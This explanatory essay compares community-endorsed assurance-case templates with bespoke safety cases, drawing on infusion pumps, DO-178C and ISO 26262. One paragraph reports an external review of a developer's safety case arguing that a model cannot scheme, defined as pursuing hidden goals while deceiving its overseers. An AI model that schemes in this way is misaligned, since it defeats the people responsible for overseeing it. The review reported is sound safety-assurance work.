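# Community-endorsed templates and bespoke assurance cases: trustworthiness, review and reuse

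## Assurance cases, templates and the choice between them

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety or security. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Industries that use assurance cases include nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and medical devices, and developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write them too.

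*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the practice largely to Britain, where the nuclear industry wrote safety cases from the 1950s as prose narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, engineers preparing a case for a reactor with a computer-based shutdown system could find no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they required the case to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the switch, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes.

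An assurance case needs an argument as well as evidence. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) compares it to a case in court. Jurors who saw fingerprints and heard witnesses, but never heard an attorney explain what the evidence proved, would struggle to relate it to the defendant, while jurors who heard only the attorney would have reasonable doubts. The international standard on the subject, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact" that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. Because the argument is tied to its context, a case for a drug pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

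The system's developer normally writes the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) takes this division of labour from Tim Kelly, who did much of the early work on assurance cases. For an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, the manufacturer writes the case and an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads it to decide whether the pump may go on sale. *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, by Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, recounts that the FDA began recommending assurance cases for these pumps because the pumps kept failing and harming patients even though international standards already governed their manufacture. Buyers also read assurance cases, to monitor a project or decide whether it should pass to its next stage. An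 AI developer may use one to decide whether to deploy a model.

### A small example

Here is a made-up fragment of an assurance case for an infusion pump. A run-time error is a fault that occurs while a program is running, such as a division by zero or an attempt to read past the end of a table in memory. Static analysis looks for such faults without running the program. A tool flags the places in the code where an error might occur, and engineers then fix the code or explain the flag.

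- Claim: the pump's software is free of common run-time errors.
- Reason: static analysis of the software left no unresolved anomalies.
- Evidence: the analysis results, with a record of what the engineers did about each anomaly.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something that somebody observed or measured. The argument step is the inference that joins them, and the middle line gives the reason for making it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes evidential steps like this one, which go from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which go from several lower claims (subclaims) to a higher one. In a full case, this claim would be one of many subclaims under a top claim such as "the pump is safe for use on patients", alongside others about the keypad, the battery alarm and the drug library. The claim is modest,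 because software with no run-time errors can still deliver ten times the right dose if somebody wrote the wrong limit into the requirements.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that a step or a piece of evidence supports its claim. In this fragment, the analysis tool may miss errors of the kinds on its list, an engineer may have closed a genuine warning as a false alarm, or the analysed code may differ from the code in the pump. Each of these undercuts the step. The claim might still be true, but the evidence no longer gives good reason to believe it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a service log showing that a pump stopped on a division by zero. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), when assessors work qualitatively, a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged.

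Developers often answer a defeater by adding a side condition, which must be true of the system for the step to be valid. Here the side conditions would be that the tool catches every error on the list for this kind of code, and that the analysed code is the installed code. Each needs separate evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use nearly the same example. A case that relies on static analysis needs a supporting argument that the analyser is sound. If the developer replaces the analyser with human inspection, the case instead needs an argument about how well the inspectors perform.

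They also give a way to think about how much a piece of evidence is worth. Good evidence has to discriminate between the claim and its negation, so they compare the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false. One measure they cite, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose good software has a 90% chance of getting a clean report. If the analyser is weak and faulty software has a 60% chance of getting one too, the measure is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. If faulty software has only a 1% chance, the measure is 0.89/0.91, or about 0.98. The report could be identical in both situations. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning real ones, preferring an informal "low", "medium" or "high". But the example shows that the strength of this fragment depends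 mostly on the quality of the analyser, which the three lines above leave out.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, puts claims in rectangles ("goals"), reasoning in parallelograms ("strategies") and references to evidence in circles ("solutions"). The current version, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), also has symbols for a challenge and for an element that a challenge has defeated. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, has much the same structure but puts more stress on the written justification of each step. Either notation can express any of the approaches below.

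### From a bespoke case to a standard

Developers can start with a blank page or with most of the argument already written.

A bespoke case has an argument that is designed for a single system, with very little fixed in advance. A regulator may set the top claim, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard sets terminology and basic structure, but the standard doesn't prescribe a notation or set requirements for the quality of the content. In the pump example, the developer decides whether to make a claim about run-time errors at all, whether static analysis is the right support for it, and what counts as resolving an anomaly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes bespoke cases as common practice in traditional engineering but argues that the practice will not scale to AI, where models change quickly and the people doing the assurance may never have written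 a safety case.

The developer can also assemble a case from patterns. A pattern is a reusable fragment of argument for a recurring problem. For example, one might use static analysis to show that a system is free of a class of errors. The reasoning is fixed, with gaps for the system's name, the list of errors and the tool. The developer chooses the patterns, fills in the gaps (called instantiation) and must show that the patterns together support the top claim. SCSC expect a pattern to come with a description of when it applies and what work remains after the developer has used it. That work can be substantial. In an infusion-pump case study in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), a theorem establishes once that a particular form of argument is sound, but anyone using the argument must still provide assurance that the models and specifications going into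 the analysis are valid.

A template is more comprehensive. Wassyng and colleagues describe it as an almost complete case structure that exists before product development starts. They would have separate templates for infusion pumps and radiation treatment machines. A template contains the claims and the reasoning, examples of the evidence required, and acceptance criteria for that evidence. It would already include the run-time-error claim, ideally with its side conditions about the analyser and a rule for when an anomaly counts as resolved. The developer supplies the product details and the evidence, and may modify some elements. The developer also decides, or ought to decide, whether the template suits the product.

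Compliance with a standard is at the far end. A standard is an agreed document on what must be done, achieved or produced, usually without the argument for why that suffices. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. The developer has some freedom in how to meet them but does not have to argue that meeting all 71 makes the software fit to fly. As Rushby notes, the committee behind the guidelines presumably had such an argument in mind but did not publish it. A standard for pumps might require a static analysis report and nothing more.

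These approaches lie on a range, and real cases mix them. A developer who rewrites half of a template is doing bespoke work on that half, and a bespoke case can cite compliance with a standard as part of its evidence.

How much of an argument is reusable is also separate from who has approved it. A template is community-endorsed when a group wider than one developer, usually industry, regulators and researchers together, has written, challenged and approved it. A company can also keep its own template that no outsider has read, which saves the company effort but gives a regulator no extra reason to trust the reasoning.

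### Argument templates and forms with headings

Many organisations use the word "template" for a form that lists the sections a document should have. When Weinstock and Goodenough wrote, FDA reviewers of the most critical medical software looked at a description of the software, a hazard analysis, the requirements, test results, a revision history and a list of unresolved anomalies, among other things. A template with those headings would help a manufacturer avoid leaving something out, but it would contain no argument, so reviewers would still have to work out what each document was supposed to prove.

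An easy way to tell the two apart is to try to raise a defeater. The statement that the software is free of common run-time errors because static analysis left no unresolved anomalies can be wrong in all the ways described above, and a reviewer can look for them. Nobody can dispute the heading "Unresolved anomalies", because a heading is neither true nor false. Here, "template" means only a reusable outline argument with its claims and reasoning in place.

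Specialists do not use the word consistently either. Weinstock and Goodenough describe a pattern as a template with usage instructions. SCSC reserve "template argument" for a pattern with gaps that are filled in from a table of data, so that the author doesn't have to redraw the same argument for each of several dozen hazards. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, calls its reusable templates "theories" and makes them sub-cases of a larger case. The useful distinction is size, with a pattern covering one recurring problem and a template outlining a whole case or most of one.

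### The question

Rushby broadly favours assurance cases, but his main reservation is about the trustworthiness of fully custom ones, because they are "likely to receive little independent review". Apart from the developers, the only people to examine such a case may be the officials who certify the system. He would therefore have most developers start from templates that a community has scrutinised.

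Independent review here means examination by people who did not build the case and do not answer to those who did, such as an FDA examiner but not a colleague from another department. Reviewers should be outsiders because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what supports a belief and overlook what counts against it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that assurance work invites this bias, since the whole job is to build a case in support of the system. An engineer with forty warnings to clear in the week before a submission, for example, is looking for reasons to call each one a false alarm, and will probably find quite a few. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they tend to be involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

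*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides some recent evidence from AI that outside reviewers find problems. It describes an external review of Google DeepMind's case that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. The reviewers found gaps that were important given the stakes of the deployment decision, and attributed them more to the state of the field than to any failing peculiar to the company. This is only one review, and while it supports the value of independent review in general, it does not establish that a template would have closed the gaps.

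The choice between templates and bespoke cases depends on three disputed points: trustworthiness, review and reuse. On trustworthiness, people disagree about whether an argument that a committee wrote before the system existed deserves more confidence than one that engineers designed for that system. Review is hard to compare because many people may examine a template's reasoning over several years, but none of them will have seen the product. The examiner who later receives the filled-in version may check only the details and the evidence. Weinstock and Goodenough count this as a benefit of previously reviewed patterns, since the examiner no longer has to study the intricacies of the argument.

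Whether it is a benefit depends on whether the argument remains valid when reused. Suppose the static-analysis step was valid for a pump whose software ran one task at a time. The next model runs several tasks at once, and the analyser does not account for interference between them. The claim can then be false even if the manufacturer fills in every gap in the template and the report shows no unresolved anomalies.

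## The case for community-endorsed templates

Rushby accepts that a ready-made argument may not suit the system that somebody applies it to. He worries more about arguments that hardly anyone outside the developer has checked. His reasoning is roughly:

- Assurance case arguments are typically huge, and people may not be able to assess large arguments reliably.
- The most effective remedy is to have many reviewers with different points of view.
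- A bespoke case may have no readers apart from its developers and the regulator.
- Committees already put shared standards and guidelines through intense scrutiny.

He concludes that developers should build most assurance cases by instantiating and customising community-endorsed templates. He would also like the committees behind guidelines such as DO-178C to structure future revisions as templates, with the argument written out.

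Size is part of the difficulty. Rushby considers a claim that depends on ten items of evidence, though for a different purpose, which is deciding how far to relax the evidence for lower-risk software. If each item independently has a 95% chance of being good enough, the chance that all ten are is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. If nine have a 99% chance and the tenth has a 50% chance, the answer is about 0.46. Rushby considers such estimates too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in the top claim, but they show why checking most of a large argument carefully isn't enough.

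Flaws can also be easy to miss. Under DO-178C, developers refine system requirements into software requirements, and must show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and are traceable to them. Rushby imagines software requirements that include a behaviour found nowhere in the system requirements. Compliance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only behaviour that the system requirements specify. Traceability might, depending on what "traceable" means. If engineers trace only the explicit conditions, they can miss an action under an "else" clause, which takes effect when none of those conditions holds. Someone who writes specifications for a living might spot this at once, while a test pilot probably wouldn't but would notice other things.

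Extra reviewers make it less likely that a flaw goes unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a given flaw and that reviewers miss flaws independently. Two reviewers will both miss it 49% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same flaws. Recruiting more of them therefore helps less than these figures suggest, which is a good reason to want different points of view as well as more people.

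The evidence that committees do this job well is mostly indirect. Rushby wrote in 2015 that modern airliners were extraordinarily safe and that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. He thinks committee scrutiny may be one reason the guidelines work, but he also says that nobody really knows why they do. Aviation has many other safeguards that could explain the record.

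He also wants templates to pass on the lessons of past accidents. In 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in England after the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. Britain then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. After that, a mine owner didn't need to have heard of Hartley to provide a second way out. Someone writing a bespoke case has to know about the relevant accidents already, look them up, or think of the danger unaided.

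### One generic case or one template per product

Rushby credits two other people with more aggressive versions of the idea, and is sympathetic to both. Alan Wassyng, a software engineer at McMaster University, proposed that the field should discourage fully bespoke cases and encourage developers to instantiate standardised templates. John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed replacing several civil aviation standards with a single generic assurance case for "design assurance", with guidelines on how to instantiate it in each technical area. The standards he would replace include those for software (DO-178C), complex hardware (DO-254), air traffic management (DO-278A) and aircraft systems (ARP 4754A).

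Wassyng (2015), in *A Template for an Assurance Case*, dates Knight's suggestion to 2008 and his own group's to a 2014 workshop. Knight's earlier work on writing the assurance case before building the system had influenced the group, but they had already started exploring the idea of replacing a standard when they learned of his plan to do so.

The two proposals differ a lot in scope. A single generic case would focus a whole industry's attention on one argument, but an argument that covers both a flight-control program and an air traffic system has to be abstract, leaving each developer a lot to fill in. Separate templates for each type of product, which Wassyng's group wants, allow more specific claims and evidence, but each template needs enough experts to scrutinise it.

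### Why infusion pumps prompted the proposal

According to FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, including numerous injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls over the same period, 14 of which the agency classed as involving a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The agency concluded that many of the events came from deficiencies in design and engineering, though some may have been user error. One pump occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two, so that 10 could become 100. Other pumps had screens that left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

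The most important fact for the template argument is that the problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. The FDA had mostly responded case by case, and many of the same problems continued. Dealing with companies individually could have worked if only one had been making bad pumps, but when many make similar mistakes, it makes more sense to work out the answer once and put it where all of them will have to read it.

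As evidence of the benefits of templates, Wassyng and colleagues give the example of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Patients died because of buffer overflows in pumps that the FDA had approved, even though commercial static analysis tools can easily detect such errors. They argue that if a template had included a claim about run-time errors, every manufacturer would have known to run such a tool, and could still have strengthened its case by other means, such as a certified compiler. The argument is plausible, but nobody observed a manufacturer using the template and catching the error.

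The FDA itself supports templates only in part. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which the FDA still lists as final guidance, recommends assurance cases but prescribes no format. It advises that any newly developed device should have its "own unique safety case", because safety cases depend on the device's design and hazards. But it also encourages manufacturers to reuse high-level structures and patterns, as long as they check that these apply to the new pump. It provides long tables of hazards with possible causes. For example, one row lists an incorrect dose as a hazard that can be caused by a failure of the mechanism that stops a key from registering twice.

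So every manufacturer can now use the lesson of the zero key. But the tables don't include an argument, as a full template would. Each manufacturer still has to work out why its particular fix is good enough, and the examiner has to follow that reasoning afresh for each pump.

### The template step by step

Wassyng and colleagues published the top level of a template for medical devices in 2015. The top claim is that the device adequately does what it was designed to do, with tolerable risk of adverse effects, in its intended operating environment. Four subclaims support it:

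- The system requirements are correct. They include the necessary safety and security constraints and the needs of the operator, including a safe and secure user interface.
- The implementation adequately complies with the requirements and has not added any unmitigated hazards.
- The system is robust to reasonably anticipated changes, and engineers can maintain it over its lifetime without making it less safe, secure or reliable.
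- The system continues to behave safely when hardware malfunctions.

According to the note accompanying this breakdown, the first two subclaims would be enough if engineers could build perfect systems: the requirements describe the right device, and the device meets the requirements. But the argument needs more than these two subclaims because real components fail and products change.

Many safety cases begin instead with a list of hazards and argue that the design deals with each one. Wassyng and colleagues object mainly that nobody can prove such a list is complete, and that a device that avoids every listed hazard but does its job badly will tempt people into workarounds. They had heard of operators removing a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. A designer who thought only about hazards might never have considered this problem,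 but one who had to show that the machine can treat its intended patients would consider it early. The template still covers hazards, but lower down, under the subclaims about requirements and implementation. The FDA's guidance, by contrast, builds the whole safety case around hazards, so a community would have to agree on even the top of a pump template.

The template also has a separate element for the reasoning that shows why the subclaims, together, establish a claim. Existing diagrams usually include a "strategy", which describes how the author divided the claim into subclaims. Wassyng and colleagues complain that a strategy often adds little to the arrows in the diagram and never shows that the subclaims are enough to establish the claim. Wassyng's talk illustrates this with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Written like a typical assurance case, the proof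 would read "Argue over the product of known primes + 1". This describes the number to construct but omits the reasoning, which is that the number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the known primes, so it must have a prime factor that is not among them.

The reasoning would have to cover, for example, a pump whose requirements assume that a trained nurse will program it, but which a hospital sends home with a patient's relative. All four subclaims could be true and the patient could still get the wrong dose. Whether this defeats the top claim depends on whether the "intended operating environment" includes the user's training. In *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues later replaced the subclaim about hardware malfunction with one stating that people will operate the system within its defined operational assumptions. That closes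 the gap, but the case must then cover hardware failure elsewhere, perhaps under the requirements.

The 2015 outline gives only the goal of the reasoning element, which is to show that the four subclaims imply the top claim. Somebody still has to write the argument. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because few engineers have the necessary skill in argumentation and the researchers who do have it disagree about how to structure these arguments. They see this as a reason for templates, since a community can ensure that the committee includes a few people with this skill, while a small pump manufacturer probably can't hire one.

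Each branch of the template ends with a description of the evidence required and the acceptance criteria it must meet to support the claim. For example, if test reports are the evidence that the software behaves as its requirements specify, the criteria might set how much of the code the tests must exercise and how many failed tests may remain at installation. Wassyng and colleagues expect this to reduce confirmation bias. It's harder to explain away a poor result if the threshold was set before the product existed.

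That is plausible, but it supports setting criteria early more than it supports templates, since a company writing a bespoke case could also fix its criteria before testing. A template has the additional advantage that some of the people who set the threshold have no stake in whether the product passes.

Real products differ, so the template needs optional branches. The method is to write a case for one pump, write another for a second pump that differs only where necessary, and compare the two. Some insulin pumps have a screen light, which affects battery use, so the branch about the light is optional. Pumps use different tubing connectors, and exactly one connector branch applies to each pump. Pumps may accept glucose readings entered by hand, sent from a meter or both, so at least one of the two branches for these methods applies. With two types of connector, these choices allow 2 × 2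 × 3 = 12 different arguments, and the reasoning must hold for all of them. Wassyng and colleagues recommend keeping the branches as independent as possible to make the structure more robust to change, but acknowledge that this is difficult and sometimes impossible.

### What a regulator gains

If every manufacturer structures its case differently, an examiner has to learn a new argument each time before looking for flaws in it, and experience with one pump helps little with the next. This is a serious practical problem for the FDA, which evaluates thousands of device submissions a year. With a common template, an examiner who has read the same argument step in twenty submissions knows where manufacturers tend to go wrong and can notice if the twenty-first has much thinner evidence than the rest.

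Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, compare software regulation with civil engineering. A Canadian standard for concrete structures requires the concrete in thin shells to have a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, so an inspector can look for the same number on every such building. The group argues that software regulators also need normal methods of evaluation and will not cope with hundreds of one-off safety cases, which give examiners little chance to build expertise. At the time, they thought templates "may help – but probably not enough". They also pointed out that the concrete standard rests on tested theory, whereas most software standards rest on anecdote. The group later became more hopeful about templates, but a template does not by itself supply the tested theory.

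Manufacturers have a similar problem. Most industrial assurance cases are proprietary, so a company writing its first one may never have seen a good example. In August 2010, four months after the FDA issued its draft guidance, an agency branch chief called the first infusion pump cases inadequate, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). A published template would at least give companies new to assurance cases an example to follow.

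Wassyng and colleagues also expect a community to be better at fixing mistakes. People in industry know what is practical, academics can propose new methods, and regulators have data on adverse events that no single manufacturer can match. When one of them finds a flaw in the template, the community can correct it for every developer who uses the latest version. With bespoke cases, a company that finds a flaw in its own argument has little reason, and no obvious way, to tell a competitor who made the same mistake.

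### A template from a car-safety standard

A committee could build a template from an existing standard. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues from McMaster and a Toyota research centre developed ten principles for doing this with ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They illustrated the principles with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

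Chowdhury and colleagues call one of the principles "Flip-It". Under the standard, developers define the product, start the safety life cycle, analyse the hazards to set safety goals, and then write a "functional safety concept" for meeting those goals. Flip-It turns each step into a claim and reverses the order. The top claim is that the developers have verified the safety concept. It rests on the claim that they have verified the safety goals, and so on down to the definition of the product.

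Another principle is to divide a claim that depends on several things into a subclaim for each. ISO 26262 grades each hazardous event by the severity of the potential harm, the probability of exposure to the situation, and how well people could control the event. The claim that the grade is correct therefore has three subclaims, one for each estimate. A third principle is to use the qualities that the standard requires of a document, such as a set of safety requirements, as acceptance criteria for using that document as evidence.

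The resulting arguments vary in strength. The grading argument is close to a proof, because the three estimates determine the grade. The argument from the flipped sequence is much weaker. Developers need the right safety goals before they can write a good safety concept, but a team could set the right goals for a cruise control and then design a concept that fails to meet them. Reversing a list of steps shows which work depends on which, but somebody still has to explain why the earlier work makes the later work correct.

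Chowdhury and colleagues counted how many of the standard's requirements each principle covers. Flip-It applies to 218 of the 349 core requirements, or 63%. The principle for joint subclaims applies to 192 of all 519 requirements, or 37%. The principle that extracts acceptance criteria applies to only 5%, so a committee might have to write many of the criteria itself. The team had not yet found a requirement that they could not include in the template. This is good evidence that the conversion is feasible, but a template could cover every clause and still contain bad arguments. The community behind ISO 26262 also approved only the requirements, so it would need to review the new argument before anyone could call the template community-endorsed.

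### Measured results

Apart from this coverage count, supporters have mostly argued for the benefits of templates without measuring them, including the benefits that matter most here: sounder arguments, less confirmation bias and more expert regulators. Wassyng and colleagues call these benefits "perceived". They also say they do not yet have proof that one structure can handle all the products in a class without too many differences, which is a basic assumption of the approach. Their support for it is preliminary work on infusion pumps and some early ideas about cars.

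The FDA measured some effects of assurance cases in a pilot with 30 pump submissions between April 2010 and August 2012, summarised in its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. With assurance cases, the agency cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but the agency's review time did not change significantly. The pilot did not compare templates with bespoke cases, and more clearances don't show that the pumps were safer. The FDA was also tightening its oversight in other ways at the time, including inspections of all 20 registered manufacturers that began in November 2011.

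The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reports an FDA official's view that preparing assurance cases was delaying submissions. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a filing on the paperwork burden, describes comments from two outsiders. One had developed a report template for infusion-pump cases and informally surveyed manufacturers, whose estimates averaged 12.83 person-months per case, with a maximum of 36. This commenter expected the work to remain significant even with a template. The other estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, at about ten hours for each of 56 hazards.

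The FDA kept its estimate of 112 hours. It replied that the commenter's 560-hour figure included work that other rules already require, and that in its experience much of the effort goes into identifying hazards and finding effective ways to mitigate them. If so, a template that supplied only the argument would save a fairly small part of the total. A template with a good list of known hazards might save more, although the manufacturer would still have to look for hazards specific to its own pump.

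## How templates resemble standards, and how they differ

Templates have almost no track record, but we could learn something about them from the long record of standards if the two are closely related. Rushby (2011) argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that they are. In his view, a committee that writes a standard in effect builds a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but usually publishes only the list of evidence it requires.

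If this is right, a template is a standard plus the argument that the standard leaves out, and turning standards into templates mostly requires better record-keeping. The airborne-software guidelines, DO-178C, are a good test because two NASA researchers, Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon, tried to recover the argument behind them.

### The argument behind DO-178C

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Only Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet all 71 objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C, 28 for D and none for E.

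In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the implicit case for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), starting with Level D. They used the committee's own words where they could and didn't invent reasons for steps that the published documents left unexplained.

The top level of the case is fairly coherent. Its main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two subclaims are that the high-level software requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Neither subclaim mentions safety, so the step from them to the main claim is valid only if a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of DO-178C seem totally unaware of this dependence.

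Lower parts of the argument lack stated reasons. The subclaim about requirements rests on three objectives at Level D: the software requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why these three are enough, so the reason they recorded is simply that showing these things is sufficient for Level D. Level C adds three more objectives about the same requirements and Level B adds another, again with no explanation of why less critical software can do without them.

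The researchers could have filled these gaps with plausible guesses, but they expected, with good reason, that every reader would then find something to dispute. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to write a comprehensive rationale, its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons and even less on which objectives belonged at which level.

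This is a problem for the simple version of Rushby's thesis. People who accept the same list for different reasons have built several partial safety cases that call for the same evidence, rather than one generic safety case. That could be a strength, since a list supported by several lines of reasoning may be more robust than a list that depends on one. But it means nobody can convert DO-178C into a template just by transcribing the committee's reasoning. The members would have to finish an argument they have so far been able to leave open, and they might settle on wording vague enough to suit everyone.

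Trying to write the argument is still useful. When Rushby did so for one short section of DO-178C, he noticed that the title of the traceability objective suggests tracing software requirements back to system requirements, while its description suggests tracing system requirements forward to software requirements, which would not catch unwanted extra software requirements.

### One objective with three purposes

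The lack of stated reasons matters most when a developer wants to use a different method. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer gives a rationale showing that the system safety objectives are still satisfied, and the current edition suggests an assurance case as one way to present it. Rushby points out that this is hard when the guidelines give no explicit rationale for their own methods. It is hard to show that an alternative serves the same purpose as the original method if that purpose was never stated.

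His example is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which Level A software must achieve. It measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the decisions in a program. Suppose (this is an invented example) that the software allows the thrust reversers to open if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has pressed an override. A weaker criterion, decision coverage, requires tests that make the whole decision come out both ways, and two tests can do that. MC/DC also requires tests that show each condition affecting the outcome independently. Four are enough here:

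| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Override | Reversers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | blocked |
| 3 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, while MC/DC could need as few as 11. According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the criterion was a compromise, because the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software but recognised that exhaustive methods were impractical.

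Engineers must write these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Because of this, Rushby thinks the objective can serve three purposes:

- Thorough testing of the code.
- Detailed requirements. Tests written from vague requirements will miss many branches in the code, so high coverage indicates that the requirements have much the same branching structure as the code.
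- Detection of unreachable code. If no test written from the requirements reaches some piece of code, engineers have to ask why it is there. It may turn out to run after all, in a situation that the requirements did not anticipate.

A developer might propose a tool that reads the code and generates tests to cover it. The tool might well test the code thoroughly, and more cheaply, but it could reach full coverage even if the requirements were vague. A programmer might also have left in a branch that opens the reversers during a maintenance check, which no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements would never trigger that branch, so it would show up as a gap in coverage. The tool would generate a test that triggers the branch and count it as covered. The developer could then report in good faith that the new method met the intent of the objective, even though two of the objective's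 three benefits had been lost.

A written argument would make this loss visible. It would include a subclaim for each purpose and a side condition that the tests come from the requirements, not the code. The tool plainly violates that condition. A reviewer could then accept the tool as support for the subclaim about thorough testing and ask for other support for the rest, perhaps a separate review of the requirements and a check that all the code traces back to them.

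This works only for purposes that somebody thought to write down. Holloway lists the purposes given in DO-178C and its companion document: to evaluate how thorough the requirements-based tests are, to give evidence that the developer verified the code's structure to the degree its level requires, and to help show that there are no unintended functions. The list omits the benefit of detailed requirements, so a template based on it would have let a developer drop that benefit while still meeting every stated purpose. A rigid rule sometimes protects against problems that nobody remembers, and explaining the rule makes it easier to replace. Written reasons still seem better overall, since developers already propose substitutes and regulators already have to judge them, but a committee should expect its first list of reasons to be incomplete.

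### Which faults a template would cure

Wassyng and colleagues list many complaints about standards for software-intensive medical devices and argue that templates would alleviate most of them. Their argument is much stronger for some complaints than for others.

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford's main complaint in *On Software Certification* (2010) is that most software standards govern the development process instead of the product. They compare pacemakers with baby walkers. An American standard for baby walkers specifies physical tests, such as one for the force needed to tip the walker when it stops against an obstruction. For pacemakers, regulators relied on generic software development standards. A good process makes a good product more likely, but it gives an examiner little evidence about a particular device. A template would help because its main claims are about the device.

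This remedy has limits, because a committee can choose the wrong claims about a product just as it can choose the wrong process. The tipping tests for baby walkers could not show whether a baby would fall down a flight of stairs, so the standard later gained dynamic tests, and Canada eventually banned baby walkers. The complaint fits DO-178C less well than many other standards. Holloway notes that developers may replace the activities it describes if the regulator approves, which he thinks may surprise people who know the guidelines only through academic criticism.

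Standards also go out of date. Wassyng and colleagues expect templates to last longer, because development methods change faster than the goals, evidence and acceptance criteria. That is plausible for the goals but doubtful for the evidence. Much of DO-178B's language about verification used the word "test", which Rushby says made it hard for developers to get credit for formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead. A template that names static analysis as evidence could age in the same way. The advantage of a template is that a committee could replace the evidence for one subclaim and see which other parts of the argument depended on it.

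A template would almost by definition supply the missing rationale, provided that the committee writes a real one. Otherwise, the template would resemble the Level D reconstruction, a complete diagram in which a reader might not notice that many explanations were missing.

Of the complaints about standards, checklist completion is the one most likely to apply to templates too. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that a template "always opens the door" to mindless compliance. They hope to counteract this with explicit assumptions, evidence requirements and acceptance criteria, and by requiring details of the specific product. These would make it harder to submit poor evidence, but a developer could still fill in every gap without thinking about whether the argument suits the product. The result could even be more misleading than a completed checklist, because it reads like the developer's own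 reasoning.

Templates may only partly resolve the smaller complaints. Clear acceptance criteria should reduce the paperwork that manufacturers produce just in case a regulator wants it. Wassyng and colleagues expect a template to be larger and more detailed than many standards, but more consistent. They think small companies would find the explicit direction easier to follow, but might need better-trained people to meet the technical requirements.

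### What both get from a committee

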